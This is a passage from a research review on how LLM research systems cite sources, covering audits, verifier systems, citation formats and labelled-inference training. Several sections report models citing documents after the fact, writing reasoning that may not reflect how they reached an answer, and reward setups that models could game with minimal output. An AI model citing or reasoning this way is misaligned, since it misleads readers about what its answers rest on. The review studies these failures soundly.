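Conflict between sources was rarer, but the assistant handled it worse. Of the answers that reached level 4, 54 had sources that disagreed. The assistant overlooked the disagreement in 32 of these, and only 5 met all the requirements. These counts come from one service, whose questions have short, definite answers. Questions about what most studies find would probably involve more disagreement.

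The first half of level 5 comes closest in these audits to testing a phrase like "experts agree". Only 9 of the 256 answers failed there, but the sample is small because most answers had already failed or had conflicting sources. The trained reward models also remained weakest on level 5.

Levels 2 and 3 test for corroboration, which is different from joint support. Two annual reports together establish that library visits rose by 12.5%, but neither confirms the other's figure. Only the library counts its visitors, so its figures have no independent source. An honest answer about the library could therefore stop at level 2 or 3 even if no better support is possible. Zhao and colleagues recognize this limit for sources with a shared origin and call it the "honest ceiling". Using their reward for every kind of question would push a model to look for second sources that don't exist, or to present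 copies as confirmation.

The researchers constructed examples of each kind of failure to train the reward model, because natural answers contained too few of the rarer ones. On 1,160 test examples built in a similar way, the small open model Qwen3-4B assigned the right level 38.3% of the time before training and 83.9% after. The much larger GLM-5.3-Flash reached 86.6% without special training, but it wrote more than six times as much text per judgment, which takes a lot of compute when a model has to score every answer during training.

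They then used the small judge to train Qwen3-8B to write answers from documents that a search had already retrieved. A different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 512 answers before and after training, on a scale where 7 means passing everything.

| Result | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average level | 2.83 | 4.19 |
| Failed at level 1 or 2 | 228 | 24 |
| Failed at level 3 (independence) | 123 | 172 |
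| Passed everything | 25 | 50 |

Much of the improvement came from more answers citing at least two sources. After training, more answers failed for lack of independence because more of them reached level 3. Among answers that reached that level, the failure rate fell from 43% to 35%, a smaller gain than the averages suggest. The reward didn't depend on whether an answer was true, so these results can't show whether accuracy changed.

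In *Super Research*, Dong, You and colleagues (2026) propose warning signs that are easier to compute. They measure what share of a report's citations go to its most cited source, and whether that source is cited throughout the text or in only one section. These measures would catch a report that relies heavily on a single review article, but would miss the copied press release, because ten articles at ten addresses look like a varied set of sources. Dong and colleagues also compare how certain a report sounds with how settled the question is in a reference graph that experts helped to build, so a report loses points for presenting an unresolved question as settled.

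Other systems also ignore conflicts between sources. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 review the full working records of two research systems on 100 tasks each. GPT-5 flagged ignored contradictions or over-reliance on one source in 10 records from Open Deep Research and 23 from Step Deep Research. It also flagged claims that the retrieved evidence didn't support in 25 records from Open Deep Research and 80 from Step Deep Research. These results may be biased because Open Deep Research itself ran on GPT-5.

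Yu and colleagues suggest that ignored contradictions and unsupported claims trigger each other, and they cite Step Deep Research as the example. Their counts don't support this for that system, where 18 of the 23 records with ignored contradictions also had unsupported claims, about the same proportion as among all its records. In Open Deep Research, unsupported claims were more common in records with ignored contradictions, at 9 out of 10 compared with 25 out of 100 overall, but ten records are too few to support a firm conclusion.

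### Which sources the system reads

An audit that starts from the retrieved documents can't reveal whether the search missed much of the relevant literature. Comparing a system's sources with a human expert's can. *InsightRAG* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for ten computer science topics that already had human-written surveys. None of the existing systems it tested found more than 11% of the works that the human survey cited.

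The systems' conclusions can still be right. Two experts surveying the same field would also choose different papers, and a random tenth of a large literature can be enough to show what most of its studies found. But a search engine's results are nothing like a random sample, as the example of the 40 studies shows, and when a report says "most studies" based only on those the system retrieved, the reader has no way to correct for that.

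Lin and colleagues' system, InsightRAG, follows citations from paper to paper and adds a new paper only if some author has described how it relates to the others. It recovered much more of the human surveys' references. However, when too many papers cite a given work, it prioritizes those that are recent or highly cited. Because of this bias, it would probably miss an overlooked study with a contrary result.

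### Judges without an answer key

Two good reports on one question can reach different conclusions. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two reports on the market for elderly consumers in Japan up to 2050. One estimates total demand under several assumptions, and the other divides older people into groups and looks for business opportunities in each. Both answer the question, and neither is the only correct answer. Controlled tests avoid this problem by asking questions whose answers are known, which is also why they include so few generalizations.

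Auditors without an answer key have mostly used language models as judges, then compared their verdicts with people's. Wu and colleagues collected 360 reports from nine current research systems and had people compare 80 pairs without knowing which system wrote each report. Their automatic judge, which used GPT-5.5, agreed with people on the overall winner, or on a tie, in 86% of cases. It agreed with them on which report had better evidence in only 59%, the lowest figure for any of the five qualities rated. Guessing among the three options (either report or a tie) would give about 33%.

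The judge agreed with people on 69 of the 80 pairs whether or not it received the results of checking claims against outside sources. Perhaps the checks seldom changed which report looked better, or perhaps the people comparing the reports weren't following up citations either. Either way, a judge's ability to predict which report readers will prefer is poor evidence that it can tell a sound generalization from an unsound one.

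There is another reason to treat the system scores in *CompareDR* with some caution. ChatGPT's research tool, running on GPT-6, came first with 83.1 points out of 100, and the judge is from the same company. LongCat-DeepResearch came second with 82.6, and Wu and several colleagues are affiliated with Meituan, which makes LongCat. The nine systems' scores for evidence alone ranged from 39.6 to 86.1, so the choice of system seems to matter a great deal, even if the exact order is doubtful.

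The other audits have similar margins of error. Hirsch and colleagues' automatic judge matched human labels for 76% of 50 sentences. Onweller and colleagues adjusted their judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but don't report a rate of agreement. A judge that is wrong about a quarter of the time can still reveal a large difference between two systems, provided it makes the same kinds of mistakes on both, but it can't establish whether a particular claim about what "most studies find" is justified.

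Readers have to settle that for themselves, and these audits don't measure how much work it takes. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes that audits measure this effort, along with how many claims have evidence attached, whether that evidence supports them, and whether the report shows the evidence against them. The paper has no results of its own, but it cites an earlier audit, DeepTRACE, in which research agents often gave one-sided and overconfident answers to debatable questions and citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across systems.

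Auditors could approximate an answer key by choosing questions that a systematic review has already covered. The reviewers will have listed the eligible studies, excluded duplicate reports of the same trial and recorded what each study found, so auditors could check a claim about "most studies" against a count. Reviewers disagree about whether some borderline studies qualify, but auditors would still notice a report that drew on only the favorable half.

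## System experiments: several citations with written reasoning steps

The researchers who built GopherCite noted that some claims need several pieces of evidence and an argument for why the claim follows. An answer can provide both by listing numbered quotes, then reasoning steps that each name the quotes or earlier steps they use, then the conclusion. For the question about the library director's training, the answer could look like this:

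| Line | Text | Rests on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q1 | "Ruth Hale, Library Director" | Annual report for 2025 |
| Q2 | "Ruth Hale trained as a civil engineer before joining the library." | Staff profile |
| S1 | Ruth Hale directs the library. | Q1 |
| S2 | Both documents describe the same Ruth Hale. | Q1, Q2, and the assumption that the library has only one employee of that name |
| Conclusion | The library's director trained as a civil engineer. | Q2, S1, S2 |

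Models often leave out the first link in a chain. If the model had left out the annual report here, S1 would have nothing to cite, and a reader or a program could notice the gap. The format also puts the assumption about the name on its own line, where a reader can dispute it.

Researchers use similar formats in mathematics and logic. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025), each step of a solution may cite only the problem statement or earlier steps. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) has the model give every step an identifier, a list of fewer than five premises, one new formula and the rule that produces it. *VeryTrace* (2026) sorts steps by type, which determines how a program checks them. For example, a computing step must contain an expression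 that software can run, and a deducing step must follow a pattern from a fixed library. Prose sources are harder to handle because a person or program has to judge whether a passage supports what a step takes from it.

### SAFE: checking each step before the next

SAFE, a system by Kwon and colleagues, assigns that judgment to a second model. The first model writes one step at a time, and each step must be one of three kinds:

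- An attribution step extracts one fact from a single passage and names the passage.
- A logical step performs one operation, such as a comparison or a calculation, on earlier steps. It may not take anything new from the passages.
- A final answer step contains only the answer.

The second model, called the verifier, checks each step before the first model writes the next. It looks for repetitive or irrelevant steps, then for facts that the passages don't support and for faulty logic. When it finds an error, it describes the problem and how to fix it, and the first model can try again up to three times.

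One question was which of two films had the director who died earlier. The model started with Chester Withey's death date, without first establishing that he had directed either film. When the model checked its own work, it accepted this step and answered with Withey's name instead of a film. SAFE's verifier rejected the step and prompted the model to supply the missing link, and the model then reached the right answer.

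Kwon and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. The table shows the average percentage of answers that another language model judged correct.

| Dataset | No checking | Self-checking | SAFE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 85.5 | 83.7 | 90.3 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 80.8 | 78.6 | 90.8 |
| MuSiQue | 63.9 | 63.3 | 75.6 |
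| Average | 76.7 | 75.2 | 85.6 |

SAFE raised accuracy by 8.8 points on average, while self-checking lowered it from 76.7% to 75.2%. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, improved in these results when it checked itself, but it got worse in a smaller test. When a different model judged the answers, self-checking lowered accuracy for all five models, by 3.6 points on average.

Part of the 8.8-point gain comes from planning, because the verifier also gives the first model instructions for its next step, even when the previous step was correct. For three of the models, accuracy averaged 75.0% without checking, 81.4% with explanations of errors only, and 86.0% with instructions as well. The verifier was also trained on questions from the same three datasets, so it may help less with unfamiliar material.

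The test left out the questions for which Kwon and colleagues' program found no unbroken path of evidence. Some of these were answerable. Others needed an unstated premise. One, for example, was about the film for which Lauren Bacall's husband won his only Oscar, but the passages didn't mention that she was married to Humphrey Bogart, and SAFE doesn't allow outside facts. The results therefore apply to questions with complete evidence, and show little about how well a verifier would handle an assumption like the one in S2.

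In a separate test, Kwon and colleagues removed one necessary passage from each question and trained the verifier to write a search query when it detected the gap. With the passages found by this search, three models answered 85.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 44.9% without them. Written steps have a practical advantage here because they let a system search for the specific fact that a step lacks.

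Stronger models gained less from SAFE. On only 300 questions, accuracy rose from 85.0% to 88.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and from 86.7% to 90.0% for GPT-5.4 mini. On MuSiQue, where a verifier should help most, GPT-5.4 mini scored 80% with SAFE and 82% without it. Both models are small commercial ones, so the leading models of late 2026 may benefit even less.

### Whether stricter citation improves answers

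SAFE changes how a model reasons as well as what it cites. Other experiments focus more directly on citation, and their results are mixed.

In June 2026, Yeginbergen and colleagues introduced FullCite, the format described earlier with a quotation after every claim. They compared three levels of strictness. At the first, they only ask the model to cite. At the second, they replace nearly correct quotations with the closest matching text in the document. At the third, they prevent the model from writing anything but exact source text inside a quotation. The table compares these answers with answers written without citations. Scores run from 0 to 100. For yes-or-no questions, they measure how well the answers separate "yes" from "no", and for the rest, how closely the wording matches a reference answer.

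| Questions | No citations | Asked to cite | Quotations repaired | Quotations forced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biomedical, yes or no | 38.6 | 81.8 | 69.5 | 63.9 |
| Biomedical, short facts | 36.7 | 42.2 | 52.6 | 52.3 |
| Experts' questions, yes or no | 49.0 | 60.7 | 48.4 | 38.5 |
| Experts' questions, lists | 17.3 | 17.7 | 20.2 | 19.7 |
| Wikipedia, short facts | 12.5 | 26.7 | 15.3 | 12.5 |

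Asking for citations helped in every row, although some gains are suspiciously large. A score of 38.6 on yes-or-no questions is about what a program would get by always answering "yes", if most of the right answers were "yes". The models may have failed to give clear verdicts without citations.

Stricter enforcement improved the answers that were biomedical facts or lists but made the others worse. On the Wikipedia questions, the models failed all their retries about 40% of the time, and the system then replied that it could not answer. On yes-or-no questions, models that were only asked to cite often gave a verdict with no citation, so Yeginbergen and colleagues see these models' higher scores as a failure of citation. That is fair if every answer must have support, but the stricter versions still lost many correct answers. The format may partly explain this loss. A "yes" is usually a conclusion,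 so no passage contains it, and FullCite has no separate line for a conclusion drawn from earlier quotations.

A model can also learn to use quotations in its reasoning. In *REFACT* (July 2026), Jin, Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B to restate facts from a long document between numbered markers while reasoning. They first trained the models to imitate examples from a stronger model, then rewarded them for the right format, the right answer, quotations that came from the known supporting facts, and quotations that were enough on their own for another model to work out the answer.

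The average score across five sets of questions rose from 53.0 to 55.3 for the smaller model and from 56.0 to 58.4 for the larger one. Both models' reasoning also became much shorter. Training on the correct answers alone barely changed the scores, which suggests that the restated facts contributed to the gain. But that comparison left out the reward-based training, so it doesn't fully separate the effect of citation from that of training.

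The two rewards for quotations had opposite effects. Adding the reward for genuine quotations lowered the average by 0.4 points for the smaller model and 1.0 for the larger. Then adding the reward for sufficient quotations raised it by 0.9 and 1.9 points. These differences are small, but the pattern makes sense, because a model can earn the first reward with a true sentence that doesn't help answer the question, while the second depends on whether the quotations together support the answer.

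Quotations that support an answer can also support another. One question asked which body of water is near the birthplace of the footballer George Mills. The trained model answered "River Thames", quoting one sentence that says he was born in Deptford and another that places Deptford on the south bank of the Thames. It also quoted a sentence about the River Ravensbourne, which separates Deptford from Greenwich, but rejected that river as less prominent. The quotations don't show which river the question means, so the answer rests on the assumption that it means the better-known one. Readers can see this assumption only because the model wrote out its reasoning.

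*Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended citation to video, audio and figures. Its test, MuRGAt, requires a model to cite the exact seconds of video or audio behind each observation. Sentences that only draw a conclusion need no citation, so the test doesn't measure whether the conclusions follow.

Wan and colleagues conclude that citing hinders simple recognition but can help with complex reasoning. Their results support this only weakly. On the recognition questions, asking for citations lowered accuracy for five of the eight models and raised it for three. On the reasoning questions, four models improved and four got worse. Most of the changes were a few points on about 100 questions, so they could easily be due to chance. The largest was for Qwen3-VL-Thinking, which rose from 51% to 60% on the reasoning questions.

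A stricter format had a clearer drawback. Wan and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash write its reasoning as a program or a structured plan and checked each operation against the evidence. On the recognition questions, the combined score for how completely and accurately the model cited rose by 9.6 points on average, but the accuracy of its answers fell by 7.4 points. SAFE had the opposite result, although both methods check evidence step by step. SAFE's verifier had been trained on similar questions and steered the model toward the answer, which may have outweighed the burden of the format. SAFE also worked with short written facts, which are easier to break into steps than a video.

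### Citations and steps written after the answer

Another way to avoid burdening the model is to let it reason without citing and add the citations afterward. In MuRGAt this worked better for observations than for reasoning. On the reasoning questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 67.3 for citation accuracy when it cited while writing and 43.7 when it added citations to finished text. Wan and colleagues found that adding citations afterward tended to attach abstract reasoning steps to arbitrary moments in the video.

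The main objection to the format is that a model may settle on an answer first and then compose quotes and steps that lead to it, even if it writes them before the answer. The steps would then misrepresent how the model reached its conclusion.

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation *faithful* only if the document supports the statement and also influenced the model when it wrote that statement. A model that already knows the capital of Germany can write "Berlin" from memory and then cite any document that agrees, which they call *post-rationalization*. The citation is correct, and the text is identical to what a faithful model would have written.

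To test for this, Wallat and colleagues took short phrases from answers by Command R+, a model designed to answer from documents. They added each phrase to a document that the model had not cited for it, then asked the question again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. They describe this as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful, but the experiment measured how often the model cited altered documents, not what share of its ordinary citations are unfaithful.

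Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control in which they planted nothing. The control showed that a rate like the 55% can be misleading, because the model often cites the same document again even when nothing is planted. This problem doesn't arise with relevant documents that the model hadn't cited. Planting words in those documents led the model to cite them in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions and in 3% on a set based on other web pages. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary.

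The model in that test was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is small and old. Three search agents trained from it with rewards for correct answers did no better overall. The test would probably have detected a difference of seven percentage points or more, so rewarding correct answers does not seem to make a model's citations much more faithful.

Khan and Bhuyan go too far in taking a moved citation as proof that the original one was no evidence of where the answer came from. The model could have learned the answer from the article about Ledger and then chosen what to cite by matching words. Either way, its citation doesn't reliably show what it used.

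A study of a model's internal workings supports this interpretation. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of its internal calculations from one run into the other to see which parts changed whether it cited. Citing depended heavily on whether a name in the question also appeared in the document. Strengthening the parts responsible for citing by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations and hardly changed the answers. Citing therefore seems to be partly separate from producing the answer, at least in this small model with documents of about a sentence.

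Some models tested in MuRGAt could process images but not sound, yet up to 31.6% of their citations were to the audio track.

This evidence is about citations, but written reasoning steps have a similar problem. Wallat and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which models relied heavily on their written reasoning for some tasks, but for others seemed to write it after reaching an answer. SAFE makes it less likely that the steps have no effect on the answer, because the model has to correct each rejected step before it continues. The model may still have settled on its answer before writing them.

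### Judging an argument by its content

One reply is that a reader can check whether an argument is valid no matter how it was produced. A mathematician may guess a theorem before finding the proof, and the proof is just as valid. Similarly, a reader who accepts Q1, Q2 and S2 has to accept that the library's director trained as a civil engineer, even if the model remembered her career from its training and looked for the documents afterward.

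This reply is right about deductions from evidence that the reader can see. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) applies the same principle to people by testing whether each step of a human-written derivation follows from only the premises the writer cited for it. A derivation can prove its conclusion and still fail this test. A step may fail because the writer left out a citation for a sound inference, or because someone translated the sentence into logic incorrectly, so a failed step doesn't show that its conclusion is false.

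The reply is much weaker for conclusions that depend on how the model chose its evidence. If a model quotes only the studies that found a benefit, every quotation can be exact and every step reasonable, but the reader can't tell from the steps that other studies are missing. The same problem arises with claims that something is absent.

The reply also depends on somebody checking the citation. Wallat and colleagues are most concerned about law and medicine, where the documents are difficult and many readers will trust a citation instead of following it. A patient who cannot judge a clinical argument may reason that the system read the guideline and is therefore probably right. That reasoning fails if the system answered from memory, even if the guideline happens to agree.

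Finally, a sound argument doesn't show how the system will behave when the documents change. If the library's annual report is updated to list a new director, a model that relies on the report will name her, while one that relies on memory may still name the old one. Designers can test this by changing the documents. Jin and colleagues used passages that contradict well-known facts and counted how often a model reverted to the remembered fact. On questions that needed one step, their training lowered this rate from 17.1% to 11.6% for Qwen3-4B and from 20.8% to 13.1% for Qwen3-8B. Restating facts seems to make these models rely more on the text, though still far from completely.

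### Length, delay and checking effort

The systems put their costs in different places.

| System | Length | Delay | What there is to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE | About 48,000 tokens processed per question | Fewer than 15 model calls on average | Every step, by the verifier |
| FullCite | A quotation of 20 to 512 characters after each claim | Up to three retries | Each claim against its quotation |
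| REFACT | 401 or 677 tokens of reasoning on average, depending on the model | One pass | Seven to nine restated facts per answer, and the steps between them |

SAFE needs less computation than its total number of tokens (words or parts of words) suggests, because the passages and earlier steps stay the same from one call to the next. The system stores its work on them, so it has to process only about 5,300 new tokens per question. The delay is harder to reduce because the model cannot write a step until the verifier has approved the previous one.

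REFACT shows that citing evidence doesn't have to make reasoning longer. It used 401 to 677 tokens, while the untrained models averaged 969 and 1,177, partly because they kept exploring after they had found enough evidence. CARE, an earlier method that also inserts evidence into the reasoning, used even more, at 1,641 and 1,204. REFACT's output is still roughly 300 to 500 words, which is a lot to read for a short answer such as the name of a river.

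Accuracy scores don't measure whether written steps help readers catch mistakes. The closest evidence comes from *HoT*, where highlighted facts saved readers time, but they still missed nearly half of the wrong answers. Steps with tidy references could be just as reassuring when the steps are wrong.

The format at least lets a designer divide the checking among software, a verifier and the reader. In the library answer, software can confirm that both quotations are exact, and a verifier can test whether S1 follows from Q1 and whether the conclusion follows from the lines it cites. The reader then has to judge S2 and consider whether the library might employ two people named Ruth Hale. An interface could show the conclusion and that assumption first, and put the other lines behind a link.

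## Training experiments: models that label their inferences

Numbered quotes and written steps make a conclusion easier to check, but they also make a short answer long. A more compact format keeps the answer as ordinary prose and attaches two things to each sentence: the source sentences behind it, and a label for what the model did with them. For the library, such an answer could look like this:

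| Sentence | Evidence | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The library had 54,000 visits in 2025. | Annual report for 2025 | Quotation |
| In March the council discussed shorter opening hours at one branch. | A longer passage in the council minutes | Compression |
| Visits rose by 12.5% from 2024 to 2025. | Both annual reports | Inference |

The last row is a *labeled inference*, a statement marked as the model's own conclusion rather than something the sources state. A reader in a hurry could check only that row. This only works if the labels are right, and people often disagree about which label is right.

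### Where the labels come from

The three labels come from *TROVE* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a dataset for testing whether models can trace finished texts to their sources. For each sentence of a text, the model has to find the source sentences behind it and label the relation. Compression covers both paraphrase and summary, and an inference has to follow logically from the source. A fourth label, *others*, covers everything else, including contradictions.

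The texts are answers and summaries in English and Chinese. GPT-4o drafted the links and labels, and eight graduate students then spent about 510 hours correcting them for 5,199 sentences.

Gemini 1.5 Pro did best of the 11 models tested, with help from a search that narrowed down the source sentences. It scored 64.9 out of 100 for finding the right sentences and 38.8 for identifying the relations. GPT-4o scored 62.7 and 36.9. Both are 2024 models. Of the 672 cases that the students had labeled inference, GPT-4o got 299 right and called 311 compression. This error is worse for readers than the reverse, because it presents a conclusion as a summary.

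### How GenProve learns to label

TROVE labels text that already exists, while GenProve, which Wei and colleagues presented in July 2026, writes the answer and its labels together. They trained GenProve on their dataset ReFInE, which uses the same labels as TROVE except "others", a category they considered too rare and too vague to train on.

GPT-4o also drafted the labels in ReFInE. Three annotators removed answers with faulty formatting or other obvious defects. Three experts then checked whether the cited sentences fully supported each answer sentence and whether each label was correct, and they revised or discarded whatever failed. The labels needed this check because GPT-4o had confused almost half of TROVE's inferences with compression. The experts still missed some mistakes, as the earlier example of the footballers' hat-tricks shows.

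Training starts from the open model Qwen3-8B and has two stages. In the first, the model learns to imitate the reference answers, labels included. In the second, which uses reinforcement learning, it writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score, or reward, has two parts:

- The content part takes each sentence the model wrote and finds the most similar sentence in the reference answer. If the two are too far apart in meaning, the sentence earns nothing. Otherwise it earns points for shared wording.
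- The evidence part takes each sentence of the reference answer, finds the most similar sentence the model wrote, and compares their links. A link counts only if the document, the source sentence and the label all match.

The evidence part uses F1, a single score that combines precision and recall, both measured here against the reference's links. Suppose the reference links "Visits rose by 12.5%" to both annual reports and labels both links inference. The model would then get these scores:

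| Links the model gives | F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Both reports, both labeled inference | 100 |
| Only the 2025 report, labeled inference | 67 |
| Both reports, one labeled inference and one compression | 50 |
| Both reports, both labeled compression | 0 |

A model that finds all the evidence and calls it compression gets the same score as one that cites two irrelevant sentences.

Wei and colleagues describe the reward as penalizing citations that don't support the claim, but it does this only indirectly, by measuring how closely the answer resembles a single reference answer. If two source sentences state the same fact and the reference links to one of them, a model that cites the other gets no reward for that citation.

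The researchers trained versions with parts removed to see what each part contributes. The wording column shows BLEU, which measures how much the answer's wording overlaps with the reference. For the rating, a language model scores both the text and the labels out of 5.

| Version | Links (F1) | Wording | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B with a prompt only | 32.5 | 35.6 | 2.25 |
| First stage only | 50.5 | 41.8 | 2.62 |
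| Both stages, content reward only | 24.7 | 11.9 | 2.20 |
| Both stages, evidence reward only | 60.3 | 24.6 | 2.71 |
| Both stages, full reward | 51.2 | 42.2 | 3.14 |

Almost all of the improvement in links came from imitation. Reinforcement learning with the full reward improved the links by less than a point, but it raised the rating. Using the evidence reward alone produced better links than the finished system, but much worse text.

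The content reward alone damaged even the wording it was supposed to improve. A likely reason is that it averages over the sentences the model wrote, so leaving out most of the reference answer does not lower the score. A model could score well by writing only one safe sentence.

### Scores by label

Wei and colleagues compared GenProve with 14 other models, which received only a prompt. The table gives F1 by label for some of them.

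| Model | Quotation | Compression | Inference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GenProve | 65.3 | 25.8 | 29.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9 | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5 | 27.4 | 14.8 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 48.7 | 7.7 | 11.3 |
| Hunyuan-7B | 37.9 | 0.6 | 16.8 |
| Vicuna-7B | 13.8 | 8.6 | 9.9 |

The scores in the table make it hard to believe the paper's claim of a "reasoning gap", in which models quote well but struggle to draw and document inferences. Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, beats both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on inference. GenProve also scores slightly lower on compression than on inference, although summarizing ought to be easier than reasoning.

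A better explanation is that the models use different boundaries between the labels. The prompt defines each label in a sentence, but its one worked example contains no inference. Gemini could easily have found the right source sentences and given most of the inferences another label, which would produce a score near zero. GenProve had seen thousands of labeled links, so it had a chance to learn ReFInE's boundaries. Quotation is also by far the most common label, so a model that labels nearly everything a quotation will do reasonably well in the first column and fail in the others.

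GenProve scored 92.4 when only the document had to be right, and 51.2 when the sentence and the label also had to match. Some of that 41-point difference comes from citing the wrong sentence in the right document, and some comes from wrong labels. TROVE scores sentences and labels separately, and the best models there lost about 26 points once the label counted.

Wei and colleagues had experts rate each model's answers to 200 questions, and across models the average ratings closely tracked the automatic judge's (a correlation of 0.94). But the human raters followed the judge's rule of scoring a label zero if the reference used it and the model didn't. Gemini's human rating for inference was 0.16 out of 5. The agreement shows that people and the judge applied the rule alike, but it doesn't show whether the reference labels were right.

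### Inferences that look like paraphrases

Some of those reference labels are doubtful. The example that opens the GenProve paper is about the causes of the English Reformation. The last sentence of its answer says that personal motives and political ambitions both contributed, and it is labeled inference. The cited source sentence says that in England "personal motives and political ambitions jointly shaped religious reform". The answer sentence paraphrases the source, so a model could reasonably label it compression, but that label would be scored as wrong.

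Another example contains the opposite mistake. A model has labeled a sentence about barbarian invasions weakening Rome's control of its territory as quotation. According to the explanation, the label should be compression, because the source describes increasing invasions and the answer summarizes their impact. But if the source describes only the invasions, the claim about their impact is a conclusion.

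The definitions make such disputes likely. One passage in the paper describes a quotation as a sentence that "copies or closely paraphrases" the source, but also assigns paraphrase to compression. The instructions for the experts tell them to correct the label if a sentence "loosely paraphrases" the source. TROVE has a similar problem, since its introduction explains inference as "expansion, generalization, or specification", which covers much that doesn't follow logically.

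These examples show that a low score for inference on ReFInE can come from a bad label, a defensible disagreement or a real failure to find the evidence. F1 doesn't distinguish between these, and a few examples can't show how many of the labels are wrong. It is fair to conclude that the models of 2025 could not reproduce ReFInE's labels from a short prompt. Tests like CiteControl are better evidence of how well they reason from several sources.

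### How far people agree

If two careful people often label the same sentence differently, no model can match them both. Researchers usually measure agreement with *kappa*, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

More than one annotator labeled a tenth of TROVE's examples. Their kappa for finding source sentences was between 0.60 and 0.74, depending on the language and the number of documents. For the relation it was between 0.49 and 0.62, and it was lowest for English texts with several documents, the kind of material GenProve uses. Zhu and colleagues call the annotation reliable, but agreement on the relations is better described as moderate. Even that level may be inflated, because the students were correcting GPT-4o's draft and a shared starting point tends to raise agreement. Wei and colleagues give no agreement rate for ReFInE.

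People can agree more closely than this on a simpler distinction. *Entailed Between the Lines* (Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes only between what a text states explicitly, including in paraphrase, and what it implies. In one example, Diane invites Sophie to a party and Sophie answers that she is too tired. The text explicitly states that Sophie claims to be tired and implies that she would rather not go. A model trained on the paper's examples then sorted statements from older datasets, and annotators who checked its decisions agreed with a kappa of 0.77.

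Counting paraphrase as explicit probably helped, since it removes the boundary that causes trouble in ReFInE. But the training examples were unusually clear-cut, because a language model wrote each one to be either explicit or implied. The implied statements also aren't strictly entailed, since Sophie might be too tired and go anyway.

The same experiments suggest a problem with automatic citation checkers, many of which are models trained to recognize entailment. In the standard training sets, only 4% to 16% of the entailed statements are implied rather than explicit. Models trained on those sets recognized 91% to 98% of the explicit statements but only 50% to 71% of the implied ones. A checker trained this way will reject many reasonable inferences, so an audit that relies on it could report them as unsupported.

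Merging quotation and compression into one label, "stated", would remove a lot of disagreement, and readers would lose little information. In TROVE it would eliminate GPT-4o's largest group of errors, the 533 quotations that it labelled as compression. It would not correct the 311 inferences that GPT-4o also labelled as compression, which are the ones readers need to know about.

### Kinds of support instead of "supported or not"

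Sarkar and colleagues want labels to show readers where to look more closely. They propose replacing the verdict "supported" with a set of support relations: direct quotation, paraphrase, deduction, induction, and deduction that depends on assumptions.

They illustrate the problem with a fictional company, Acme, whose report contains the sentence "Total revenue reached $847.2 million". They asked four commercial systems for Acme's revenue in the second quarter of 2025. One gave just the figure, another quoted it with the words around it, and a third rounded it to "over $847 million". The fourth wrote that revenue was US$847.2 million, which relies on taking "revenue" in the question to mean total revenue. An ordinary check would pass all four answers, although only the last depends on how the reader understands the question.

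Their scheme separates deductions from inductions, while ReFInE would label both as inference. "Visits rose by 12.5%" is a deduction that anyone can verify with a calculator, but "The county's libraries are growing" is an induction that also depends on what "growing" means. With the same label on both, a reader would not know which one to question.

Since almost any inference needs some unstated premise, Sarkar and colleagues worry that categories based on assumptions could multiply without end. They suggest keeping a distinction only if trained annotators can apply it reliably and it makes a difference to readers. That is a sensible test, but their paper is a proposal and has no data. TROVE's results are discouraging about reliability, since its annotators agreed with each other only moderately when using four labels, and finer labels would probably lower agreement. Testing whether a distinction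 makes a difference to readers requires experiments with them.

It is also unclear what a label should attach to. A sentence may contain both a quotation and a conclusion, and its evidence may include conflicting passages. ReFInE labels each link separately, which works for mixed sentences but works badly when sources support a claim jointly. The label for the 12.5% rise, for example, belongs to the two annual reports together.

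Some schemes avoid part of the disagreement by using a simpler test. Buchmann and Gurevych call a document's relation to the answer *explicit* if the answer appears in it word for word and *implicit* if it doesn't. A program can assign these labels by searching for the string. For the question about the director's training, the staff profile would be explicit and the annual report implicit, so the reader can see that the profile alone may not be enough. Buchmann and Gurevych separately record whether the answer needs one document, a chain of facts, or a combination of facts that produces something new, such as a time span.

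*CiteEval* (2025) sorts statements by whether they are based on the retrieved sources, the user's question, earlier parts of the answer, or the model's own knowledge. The third category is useful for derived conclusions. If an answer has already cited sources for both visit totals, "visits rose by 12.5%" is based on the two sentences that state them and needs no new source.

### Marking what the model already knew

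Neither TROVE nor ReFInE has a label for facts that a model adds from memory, though these are often the unstated premises of an inference. Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation*, trained models to cite such facts. Each reference is either an exact extract from a document or a passage that the model writes from its own knowledge, with a confidence score.

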